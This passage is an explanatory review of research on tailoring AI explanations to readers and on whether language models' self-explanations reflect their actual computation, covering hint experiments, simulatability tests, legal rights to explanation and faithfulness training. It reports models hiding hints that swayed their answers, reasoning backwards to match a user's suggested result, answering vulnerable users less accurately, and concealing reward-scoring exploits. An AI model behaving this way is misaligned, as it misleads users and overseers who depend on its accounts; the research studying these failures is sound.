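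GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may well make fewer such mistakes, but the reading-level score is a weak measure whichever model is used. An evaluator could list the facts the reader needs, count how many the new version omits or changes, and separately count the claims it adds. Some omissions should count more than others, since a missing drug interaction can do more harm than a missing date.

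### Studies with readers

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested explanations written by a recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Data scientists often explain a predictive model with charts, such as one showing how much each of a patient's attributes raised or lowered a predicted risk. Many of these charts are hard to read without training. GPT-5.6 Sol received seven of them as images, with background information, and wrote an explanation of each.

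The 128 participants saw all seven charts twice, once with the explanation and once without, in an order that varied between participants. They then rated statements such as "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5. With the explanations, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the model's prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose for all seven charts, and people with the least experience of such tools gained the most.

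These ratings don't show that the participants understood the predictions better, because nobody tested them on what the charts meant. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations can make readers more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The extra trust would be useful only if it went mainly to correct predictions, which the experiment did not measure.

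The explanations also included information that wasn't in the chart. Truss and colleagues instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to show how the chart helps real users and to include any accuracy improvements reported in the original research. For a chart that marks suspected faults on a circuit board, the explanation included the finding that such images had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Participants who saw only the chart didn't get this information, and anyone could reasonably trust a system more after reading it. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a clearer explanation from the effect of favourable evidence.

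The prompt asked for one text suitable for "non-technical users, engineers, and decision-makers", and everyone read the same text, so the study doesn't test tailoring either. The larger benefit for inexperienced people may mean that experts need something different, or only that experts could already read the charts.

Specialists seem to want explanations that fit their knowledge. Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026), in *Understanding on the Edge*, asked 27 software professionals to rate GPT-4.1's explanations of why a program treats two similar inputs differently. For example, an address checker accepts a name with one dot in the middle but rejects the same name with two dots in a row. Of the ratings for clarity, correctness, completeness and usefulness, 63.5% were positive and 17% negative. In their comments and in six interviews, participants favoured adjusting the depth of explanations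 to the reader's expertise.

Some professional readers did not recognise a false claim that GPT-4.1 had made up in its explanation of a program that creates calendar dates. Most ratings of the explanation's correctness were between 1 and 4 on the five-point scale, with a median of 3. The professionals rated its usefulness lower, with a median of 2. A developer therefore can't assume that the technical version of an explanation is safe just because its readers are experts. However, these experts saw at most 150 characters of explanation and didn't see the program's code.

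A direct test of tailoring would need at least two versions of an explanation and two groups of readers. Some people in each group would read the version meant for the other group, and the test would measure what all the readers learned. Suppose laypeople answer 80% of questions about a diagnosis correctly after reading the plain version and 50% after the technical one, while doctors score 90% with either. The plain version would then suit both groups, and tailoring would only add another chance to make a mistake. If doctors instead scored 90% with the technical version and 70% with the plain one, each group would need its own version. Neither Truss and colleagues nor Akbarova and colleagues made this comparison, so their results can't show whether tailored explanations work better than one well-written text for everyone.

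### When the answer changes with the user

To tailor an explanation, a model needs information about the reader. That information can also change the answer itself, which goes beyond tailoring as defined above. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They put a short invented biography of the user before each question and varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The questions came from one set about science and another about common misconceptions, and their right answers were the same for every user.

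GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B tended to answer less accurately when a biography described the user as having less education or weaker English, and the effect was strongest when it described both. Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer about 11% of questions from less educated users with weaker English, compared with less than 4% when there was no biography.

This can happen even when users don't describe themselves. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the clinical facts, for instance by adding typos or hesitant wording. The four models they tested became more likely to advise patients to care for themselves at home. For a seriously ill patient, that is a different medical recommendation, even if the explanation is clear and friendly.

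Both studies are good evidence that answers can vary with the user. But they used models that developers have since replaced, so we can't infer from them how often this happens with the leading models of 2026.

Some differences between users should change the answer. People who grew up where tuberculosis is common are more likely to have it, so a calibrated system should give them a higher probability of having it. A user's spelling and years of schooling could also be weak evidence if they are associated with living conditions that spread the disease. A rule against using any personal information would therefore make some diagnoses worse.

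Information about the patient can affect the diagnosis, whether he or his doctor asks, but information about the reader should affect only the explanation. If a patient, his daughter and his doctor each enter the same medical record, the system should give all three the same answer, tuberculosis with 0.40 confidence. An evaluator can test this by keeping the record fixed and changing only the description of the reader.

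The test is harder when patients ask about themselves, because the same sentence describes both the patient and the reader. "I left school at 14" may be a reason to use shorter words, but it may also be weak evidence about the patient's health. One solution is to produce the diagnosis from the medical facts first and give the model the reader's preferences only when it writes the explanation. Someone would still have to decide which facts count as medical, and the explanation could still contain omissions or errors.

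### What standards and law require

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats audience as part of what makes an explanation good. Its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which is guidance and not law, sets out four principles:

- Explanation: a system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended readers can understand the explanation.
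- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The second principle calls for tailoring explanations to their audience, because an explanation that a doctor understands may be meaningless to a patient. The third limits this tailoring, since a version for patients can be shorter but can't give a different reason. An explanation can satisfy either principle without satisfying the other. Deep Blue's search tree, for example, would be an accurate explanation of a chess move but not a meaningful one.

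European law requires a similar combination for some decisions. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman in Austria whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract for €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The firm argued that it did not have to tell her anything more because the information was a trade secret.

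It had told her that it weighted certain data about her equally, and had sent her a score that suggested very good credit. Anyone reading that explanation would have expected the company to accept her. The information was easy enough to understand but did not explain the result.

The Court ruled that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The complexity of the system does not excuse a firm from explaining it. If the real assessment differed from the one the firm had shown her, the firm also had to explain the difference.

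Under the judgment, a national court could accept as sufficient an explanation that tells the person the extent to which a change in their personal data would have led to a different result. Suppose a firm scores an applicant from 0 to 100 on each of three factors, averages the scores and requires at least 60. If she has 80, 20 and 50, her average is 50 and the firm rejects her. The firm could truthfully tell her that it weighted all three factors equally, but that would give her nothing to challenge. If it tells her that a score of 50 on the second factor, her address history, would have been enough, she can check whether the firm has the right addresses.

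This explanation is also easier to put in plain language than the formula, and a specialist can verify it by changing the data and running the system again. But several other changes might also have reversed the decision, and whoever writes the explanation chooses which to mention. A firm could mention only the change that attracts the least criticism.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the firm to disclose much more, including its formula, her value on each factor and a list of other people's scores. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not require the firm to send her all of this. If a firm believes the information it owes contains trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person can see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is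 involved.

So the judgment allows the applicant and the authority to receive different material about one decision. The applicant needs a short account she can use to contest the decision, while the authority can see the protected details and check whether that account is accurate. This is similar to the patient and the auditor receiving different versions, except that here the law lets the authority, as the more expert reader, decide what the applicant may see.

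Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. According to the text in Mishcon's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on an AI system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers the effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human made the decision, whereas the GDPR right in the Austrian case applies only to fully automated decisions.

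The right covers only the "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, except those that run critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or sort emergency patients by urgency. Most diagnostic software would instead be high-risk as part of a regulated medical device, so a patient could not normally use Article 86 to ask why it suggested tuberculosis. The GDPR right would rarely help the patient either, because a doctor usually makes the final diagnosis.

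Article 86 does not specify how an explanation should differ between readers. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The Court set this standard when interpreting the GDPR, not the AI Act, but Article 86's phrase "clear and meaningful" could be read the same way.

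It is also unclear when people can start using the right. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, Sozialministerium (2025), gives 2 August 2026. That is still the general starting date in *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, as amended this summer, and Article 86 has no separate date. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that determine which Annex III systems count as high-risk. On a literal reading, Article 86 already applies but does not yet cover any systems.

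Even after that date, people may not be able to use Article 86 against every listed system. Under the new regulation, the AI Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A bank that keeps an old credit-scoring system unchanged could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86. Until a court settles these questions, an applicant rejected by a fully automated system has a much stronger claim under the GDPR.

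## Whether an explanation reflects the computation

An expert could compare the Austrian firm's explanation with the formula it had applied. No such formula is available for a language model. Its developers can record every activation that led to a diagnosis, but the record is billions of numbers rather than a reason in words. If a patient asks why the model suggested tuberculosis, it generates a self-explanation, which may or may not match the computation that produced the diagnosis.

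Suppose the model answers "TB" for the patient with the bloody cough because his referral letter contains the note "TB?", and would otherwise have answered "pneumonia". An explanation that cites his fever, his cough and his brother's illness is plausible and medically sound but unfaithful, because it leaves out the note that decided the answer. "I followed the note" would be faithful, although copying a colleague's guess is poor reasoning. A doctor who checks the medical logic therefore learns whether the reasoning is correct, but not whether the model used it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can give a wrong answer and faithfully report the bad reasoning behind it.

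Researchers also use "faithful" in two senses, which *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it describes how the model reached its answer. A reasoning trace has causal faithfulness if the answer depends on the text of the trace. An explanation written after the answer can't be causally faithful, because the answer already exists. A trace can be causally faithful and still mislead. For example, if the note "TB?" leads the model to write "the brother's illness points to tuberculosis", and that sentence leads to the diagnosis, the answer depends on the trace but the trace doesn't mention the note.

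### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. They broke its activations down into features, patterns that each respond to something recognisable, and worked out which features influenced which. The model computed the sum along two paths at once. One path combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model answered 95.

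When the researchers asked how it had got this answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and it gives the right answer, but the researchers found no sign of it in the computation. The explanation is partly right, since the model did add 6 and 9. The feature that adds these digits also helped the model complete the year in a journal citation. When the researchers swapped it for the feature that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

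The researchers suggest that the mismatch comes from training, which did nothing to make the model's explanation match its method. The model learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe it, but learned to add through many small adjustments that made its predictions more accurate.

This example covers one sum in one small model. The tracing technique captures only part of what a model computes, and it requires access to the activations. Most tests of faithfulness are behavioural. Researchers change the input or the reasoning trace and see how the output changes. These tests can show which facts influence an answer, but they show much less about the steps in between. For example, someone who believed that Claude carries the one would still correctly predict its answers to other easy sums.

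### Hints that the explanation should mention

In one behavioural test, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. The hint may be a professor's opinion, an answer the model supposedly gave earlier, or a leaked answer key. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues tested models with six kinds of hint in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace can still be incomplete.

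Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, 41,832 runs in total. The share of influential hints that the models acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models acknowledged following their own supposed earlier answers least often, 35.5% of the time.

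Young (2026) examined the 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer suggested by a hint in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*. Young searched both the reasoning traces and the answers shown to users for keywords such as "professor" or "leaked".

| Where a keyword appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

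Someone who reads only the answer would therefore miss most of these influences. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the most open model in the earlier comparison, mentioned the hint in its trace but not in its answer in 92.5% of cases. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in none of its 819 answers, although keywords appeared in 93% of its traces. Qwen3.5-27B was much more consistent, mentioning the hint only in its trace in 19.6% of cases.

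A trace can mention a hint without acknowledging that it influenced the answer. For example, it may report that a professor favours B, go through some physics, and settle on B without connecting the two. A keyword appeared in the trace in 97.5% of the cases where a model followed the professor, but another model judging nearly the same cases found that only 53.9% of the traces acknowledged the professor's influence. Other keywords, such as "source" and "pattern", can appear in a science question for unrelated reasons. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between published figures mean little.

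The keyword study may also count some hints as influential when they were not. It includes every answer that matches the hint, even if the model would have given the same wrong answer anyway. Suppose a model gets 30% of four-option questions wrong without hints, and its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options. If it ignored every hint, its answer would still match the hint 10% of the time. In those cases, an explanation that leaves out the hint would be faithful.

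How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends heavily on the kind of hint. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving logical puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A user therefore can't predict from a single rate how often a model will acknowledge some other influence.

Hint experiments are good at catching a particular omission, because the researcher knows what the explanation should have contained. They can't show that an explanation is complete, since a model that mentions every planted hint may still omit other influences on its answer. They also depend on the hints influencing the model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hints influence newer models less and less, so there are fewer cases to measure. They quote Anthropic's admission, in its documentation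 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning is faithful.

### Changing a word in the question

Researchers can also test explanations with ordinary words instead of misleading hints. Siegel and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions, then checked whether the inserted word changed the model's answer and whether the new explanation mentioned it. In some questions, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

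In one pair of sentences, a teacher tells her students to be quiet in a museum, and a teacher tries to have her class enjoy a field trip. Qwen2.5-72B predicted with certainty that the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted the second. When "exultantly" was added to describe how the class enjoys the trip, the model gave a 97% probability to a contradiction, and its explanation mentioned the word. In another pair, an older man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and an older man is outdoors. The model again predicted neither relation, with near certainty. When "greyish" was added to describe the building, it gave a 94% probability that the first sentence implied the second. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it did not mention "greyish".

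The simplest score is the share of influential words that the explanations mention. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation, which would tell the reader nothing about what mattered. Siegel and colleagues therefore prefer a correlation. For each inserted word, let I be 1 if it changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentioned it and 0 otherwise. Their score, phi-CCT, is

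phi-CCT = corr(I, M)

The score is 1 if the explanations mention exactly the inserted words that changed an answer, and its expected value is 0 if whether a word is mentioned is unrelated to whether it changed the answer. An older version of the score uses how far the inserted word shifted the model's probabilities, which developers of commercial models don't always reveal. The simpler score accounts for 92% of the variation in the older one.

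The correlation also has a weakness, because it depends on how many of the inserted words change an answer. The table compares two hypothetical styles of explanation. The longer explanations mention 80% of the words that changed an answer and 20% of those that didn't, while the shorter ones mention 40% and 2%.

| Explanations | phi-CCT if half the words matter | phi-CCT if 1.4% of the words matter |
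|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Shorter | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The ranking reverses even though neither style has changed. When few words matter, nearly all the words mentioned in the longer explanations made no difference. The 1.4% is realistic because it is the share of insertions that changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer on one of the datasets. To avoid this problem, Siegel and colleagues asked models for explanations of several lengths, recorded both mention rates for each, and calculated the area under the resulting curve. This score, F-AUROC, runs from 0.5 to 1 and doesn't depend on how common influential words are. A model that could write in both styles from the table would score 0.83.

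Explanations can score well on any of these measures without drawing on any information about the model's own computation. Anyone asked to explain why the museum sentences contradict each other would mention "exultantly". If a model judges sentences roughly as people do, and explains them as people would, its explanations will mention many of the influential words. Siegel and colleagues recognise that plausibility and faithfulness probably don't conflict on common-sense questions like these. Cases like "greyish", where the word's influence makes no sense to a person, are a harder test.

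In another version of the test, the model chooses the change itself. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had models classify a film review or a pair of sentences, and then edit the text as little as possible to change their own classification. They gave the edited text back to the model and counted how often its classification changed. Success shows that the model can find an edit that changes its classification, but not that the edited words were the main reason for the original one.

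Kalyvas and colleagues also found that explanations can become more plausible but less faithful. When they asked models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits more closely matched the passages that human annotators had marked, but changed the models' classifications less often. A reviewer who judged the edits by how well they matched human judgement would therefore have preferred the ones that were a worse guide to the model's behaviour.

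### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning trace

To test causal faithfulness, researchers alter a reasoning trace before the model gives its answer. Suppose they change "6 + 9 = 15" to "6 + 9 = 14" in a trace for 36 + 59. If the model then answers 94, its answer depended on that line. If it still answers 95, it either didn't use the line or noticed the mistake.

In experiments that Young summarises, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning traces short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes. Models could still reach correct answers after these changes, and the answer depended on the trace much more for some tasks than for others. Young also cites two studies from 2026 that suggest the end of a trace often matters least. Ye and colleagues found that tokens had less and less effect on the answer after the first 70% to 85% of the trace. Boppana and colleagues concluded from activations that models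 often settle on an answer early but keep producing reasoning.

A stated reason may still have affected the answer even if altering the trace leaves the answer unchanged. If a researcher deleted the sentence about the patient's brother from the trace, the model could still get the same information from the medical record. The diagnosis would stay the same even if the model had based it on the brother's illness.

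A change in the answer can be misleading too. In the study of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers also asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4, although the cosine is actually about 0.755. Its features showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the trace led to those instead. On an easier problem, finding the square root of 0.64, the model got the right answer whatever they suggested.

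The trace for the cosine problem would probably pass a test of causal faithfulness, because the final answer follows from the 0.8. A reader would still be wrong about where the 0.8 came from. A researcher can discover this error only by changing the hint as well as the trace.

### Whether explanations help predict the model

The most favourable evidence comes from tests of simulatability, which measure how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on other inputs. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on seven sets of yes-or-no questions. In one set, the model decides from a patient's description whether the patient has heart disease. Others cover diabetes, income, employees leaving a company and moral dilemmas.

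Their test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question about one patient and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick another real patient whose record differs in at most two details.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees both records and the first answer, and predicts what the model will answer for the other patient. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it.
4. The model answers the question about the other patient, which shows whether each prediction was right.

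If A is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and B its accuracy with them, the gain is B − A. Since a predictor that is already right 90% of the time can improve by only 10 points, Mayne and colleagues also calculate the share of the possible improvement:

normalised gain = (B − A) / (1 − A)

For example, a rise from 70% to 80% is a gain of 10 points and a normalised gain of 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%.

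Explanations from all 18 models improved predictions. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gain from 11.0% to 36.5%. For the best models, explanations removed about a third of the prediction errors. The conclusion held with different predictors or prompts, with reasoning traces in place of explanations, and with larger differences allowed between the records.

Some of the remaining errors occur because a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, which makes it impossible to predict perfectly. Mayne and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B the same questions repeatedly and estimated that the highest possible normalised gains were 77.8% and 91.0%. The actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100% for either model.

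An explanation could also help just because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were better for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. The researchers see this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The advantage held even for the Gemma 3 models, which don't write a reasoning trace they could consult.

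That advantage was small in the same comparison. For GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. So explanations from a model with no access to GPT-5's computation beyond its answer provided nearly nine-tenths of the benefit, and the share was even higher for the other four families. Most of what helped the predictors was general reasoning that leads to a particular answer, rather than information available only to the model itself.

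The averages also include the roughly 5% to 15% of cases in which the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. The rate was 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

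Mayne and colleagues did not find a general pattern of concealed gender preferences, although this example looks like one. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. The models seem to have been worse at describing how they used the most relevant facts than at disclosing social bias. However, moral dilemmas had the lowest normalised gain of the seven sets, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes.

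In early results, explanations also tended to be more helpful when the model reported higher confidence. If this holds up, answers given with low confidence may also come with less reliable explanations.

### How helpful explanations can leave out hints

These results are compatible with the hint experiments. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease from age and chest pain, but copies a doctor's guess whenever the record contains one. Its explanations describe exactly how it uses age and chest pain and never mention a guess. On records without guesses, an observer who read the explanations could predict every answer, so the normalised gain would be 100%. On records where a guess had changed the diagnosis, the model would acknowledge that influence 0% of the time.

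Mayne and colleagues use patient records that contain medical details and no planted hints, so their test measures how well explanations describe the use of ordinary evidence. An explanation of a diagnosis normally discusses such evidence, whether or not the model has any insight into itself, but explanations would normally leave out hints such as a leaked answer key or a professor's opinion. The two kinds of experiment also set different standards. A normalised gain of 36% leaves nearly two-thirds of the possible improvement unachieved, while a hint experiment counts each omission as a failure.

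Which result matters more depends on the reader. A model's explanation can give some help to a doctor who wants to know how its diagnosis might change if the patient were older. An auditor looking for improper influences should give more weight to the hint experiments, because an explanation that mentioned such an influence would often be less convincing.

### Whether larger models are more faithful

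Studies disagree about whether explanations become more faithful as models grow.

| Study | Models | Measure | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siegel and colleagues | 75, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | Influential words mentioned | Larger models better within each family |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | 10, with 1 to over 70 billion parameters | Model's own edit changes its answer | 12 percentage points more per doubling |
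| Mayne and colleagues | 18, open and proprietary | Normalised gain | Upward for open models, no clear trend for proprietary ones |
| Young | 12, with 7 to 685 billion parameters | Influential hints acknowledged | Weaker than the effect of training and model family |

The gain of 12 points per doubling in parameters can't continue for long. Going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters takes about six doublings, which would add around 74 points to a score that can't exceed 100. The score also depends on editing skill. A very small model may fail because it can't write a suitable sentence or follow the instructions, even if it has accurate information about its own decisions. If so, scores would rise quickly with model size at first, then flatten once all the models could do the task.

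Mayne and colleagues suggest a similar pattern for their own results. Very weak models explain themselves poorly, but above a modest level of ability, larger models don't reliably explain themselves better. They also found little benefit from having models reason for longer. The largest models compared by Siegel and colleagues and by Kalyvas and colleagues are much smaller than some open models, so the upward trends in those comparisons may come mostly from the range where size still helps.

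Larger models may even give less informative final answers. In Young's keyword study, the trace mentioned the hint but the final answer did not in 88.3% of cases for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, compared with 58.9% for the smaller OLMo-3-7B-Think. This comparison covers only one pair of models.

### Do these tests suit self-explanations?

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for language models' self-explanations. They began with three reasons to doubt that these explanations are faithful.

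The first claim, that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, is too strong as a general rule. The argument for it is that a model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, and the addition example supports this. But Gemma 3 27B used a stored evaluation of its answer when rating its confidence. The small advantage of self-explanations over other models' explanations also suggests that they contain some information other models lack.

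Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that asking for an explanation can change the decision it is supposed to explain. Researchers can avoid this by collecting the answer before they ask for the explanation, and Siegel and colleagues tested models in both orders. Finally, Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that models may give coherent but misleading explanations because of bias, hallucination or a tendency to agree with the user. This warning is a good reason to test explanations, but it is in tension with their main conclusion, because some of the studies they cite as grounds for doubt used the kind of test they criticise.

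That main conclusion is about tests that change the input and compare the outputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues take three assumptions behind such tests from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg and argue that none holds for language models.

**One assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.** Herrewijnen and colleagues object that even one model can give different answers and explanations to the same question on different runs. A change after an edit might therefore be due to chance. Researchers can reduce this problem by always taking the most likely token, as Siegel and colleagues did, or measure it with repeated runs, as Mayne and colleagues did. The addition example is a more serious problem for the assumption, because carrying the one and combining two parallel paths give the same sums. Behavioural tests are therefore limited in what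 they can show about a model's method, but they can still show which facts affect its answer.

**A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.** The objection is that trivial changes, such as removing a comma, can change a model's answer. One reply is that the comma did influence the answer, so an explanation that cites only medical evidence is incomplete. But the objection matters for interpreting the results, because if "greyish" changed the answer only because any extra word would have done so, the model did not use the colour of the building as a reason. To test this, a researcher could insert several other harmless words in the same place and see how often the answer changes. If harmless words change 3% of answers and a professor's opinion changes 30%, the effect of adding extra words can explain only about a tenth of the opinion's apparent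 effect.

Many tests delete the words an explanation cites, on the expectation that the answer will change. This assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model may fall back on general knowledge, and still label a review as positive or negative after losing every word that expresses an opinion. They accept that an unchanged answer can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation, but it isn't conclusive. If a patient has both an infected brother and a positive sputum test, either could be enough for a diagnosis of tuberculosis, so deleting one would change nothing even though the model used both. Tests that change several details together are less exposed to this problem. Mayne and colleagues' records can differ in two details at once, and they come from real data, which also addresses the complaint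 that artificial edits produce unnatural text.

The objections justify better controls and more cautious conclusions, but they don't show that the tests are useless. They are also weaker against simulatability, because a simulatability test measures whether an explanation improves predictions and doesn't assume that similar answers come from similar reasoning. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave simulatability out of their discussion because they regard it as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

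Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge explanations by whether they help people make decisions. A doctor could treat a model's explanation as an argument and, without knowing how the model reached its answer, check whether the patient's brother had tuberculosis and whether that makes the diagnosis more likely. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs some way to measure faithfulness. Auditors need such a measure even more, because their job is to find out what the system did.

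### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't seem to solve the problem. Young reports that in Chen and colleagues' experiments, rewarding correct answers made traces somewhat more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training taught models to exploit flaws in the scoring, the models mentioned the exploits in their traces less than 2% of the time.

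Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward faithful explanations directly. They give the example of a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. A model might answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the question states that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model may answer that Jordan wanted to take credit. The explanation should then mention "secretly". If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out. The reward is

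reward = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

where I and M again record whether the word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Half of the training examples contained a word that changed the answer and half did not, so a model that always or never mentioned the word would receive an average reward of only 0.5.

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B separately on two kinds of inserted text: random words, and statements of opinion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The models' phi-CCT scores were near zero before training. On new questions from the same datasets, training on random words raised them to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen, and training on opinions raised them to 0.664 and 0.607. If a model makes both kinds of mistake equally often on a balanced set, a score of 0.664 means that its explanations treat the inserted text correctly 83%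 of the time.

The paper also tested a simpler kind of training, in which the model learned only to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the insertion had changed its answer. The models became much better at this, but their explanations still tended to leave the influence out, so being able to detect an influence was not enough to make a model disclose it. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because the paper gives both kinds of training identical scores on opinions, which may be an error.

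The improvement carried over well to new datasets, where scores reached 0.691, but poorly to the other kind of insertion. Llama trained on random words scored 0.178 on opinions, which by the same conversion means it treated 59% of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on opinions did not help Llama with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer between the two kinds. Most of what the models learned seems specific to the kind of influence they were trained on.

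The scores may also overstate how faithful the explanations became. Before training, Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions mattered, and they did not update this as the models changed. By the end of training, an inserted word might no longer have had the influence that the reward was based on. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final evaluation used the original or the trained models' decisions. If it used the original models' decisions, the scores measure how well the explanations describe the models before training.

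Another weakness is that the reward depends on whether the word appears in the explanation, not on what is claimed about it. "The word 'secretly' did not affect my decision" would count as a mention and earn the reward exactly when the word had affected the decision. Cheah and colleagues checked for two simpler ways to game the reward. The models weren't copying long passages from the question, but their explanations became shorter, especially when they left out the inserted word. A short explanation is less likely to mention something irrelevant, but it may also leave out context that a reader needs.

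Developers could instead reward explanations that help an observer predict the model's other answers. Mayne and colleagues suggest using their normalised gain this way, and *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a related approach for reasoning traces. This would avoid rewarding an explanation just for containing a word. But it would still train the model only on the changes its developers thought to include, and the weak transfer between random words and opinions suggests that explanations could still omit other influences.

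## Whether a tailored explanation can stay faithful

Even when a language model writes only one explanation, it can leave out what decided its answer. Writing separate versions for patients and doctors might make this worse. The argument is that any explanation a person can read leaves out most of the computation, that the intended reader determines which parts are left out, and that a system rewarded for satisfying readers will learn to leave out whatever would make them doubt its answer. If so, a tailored explanation depends more on what its readers want to hear than on what produced the answer.

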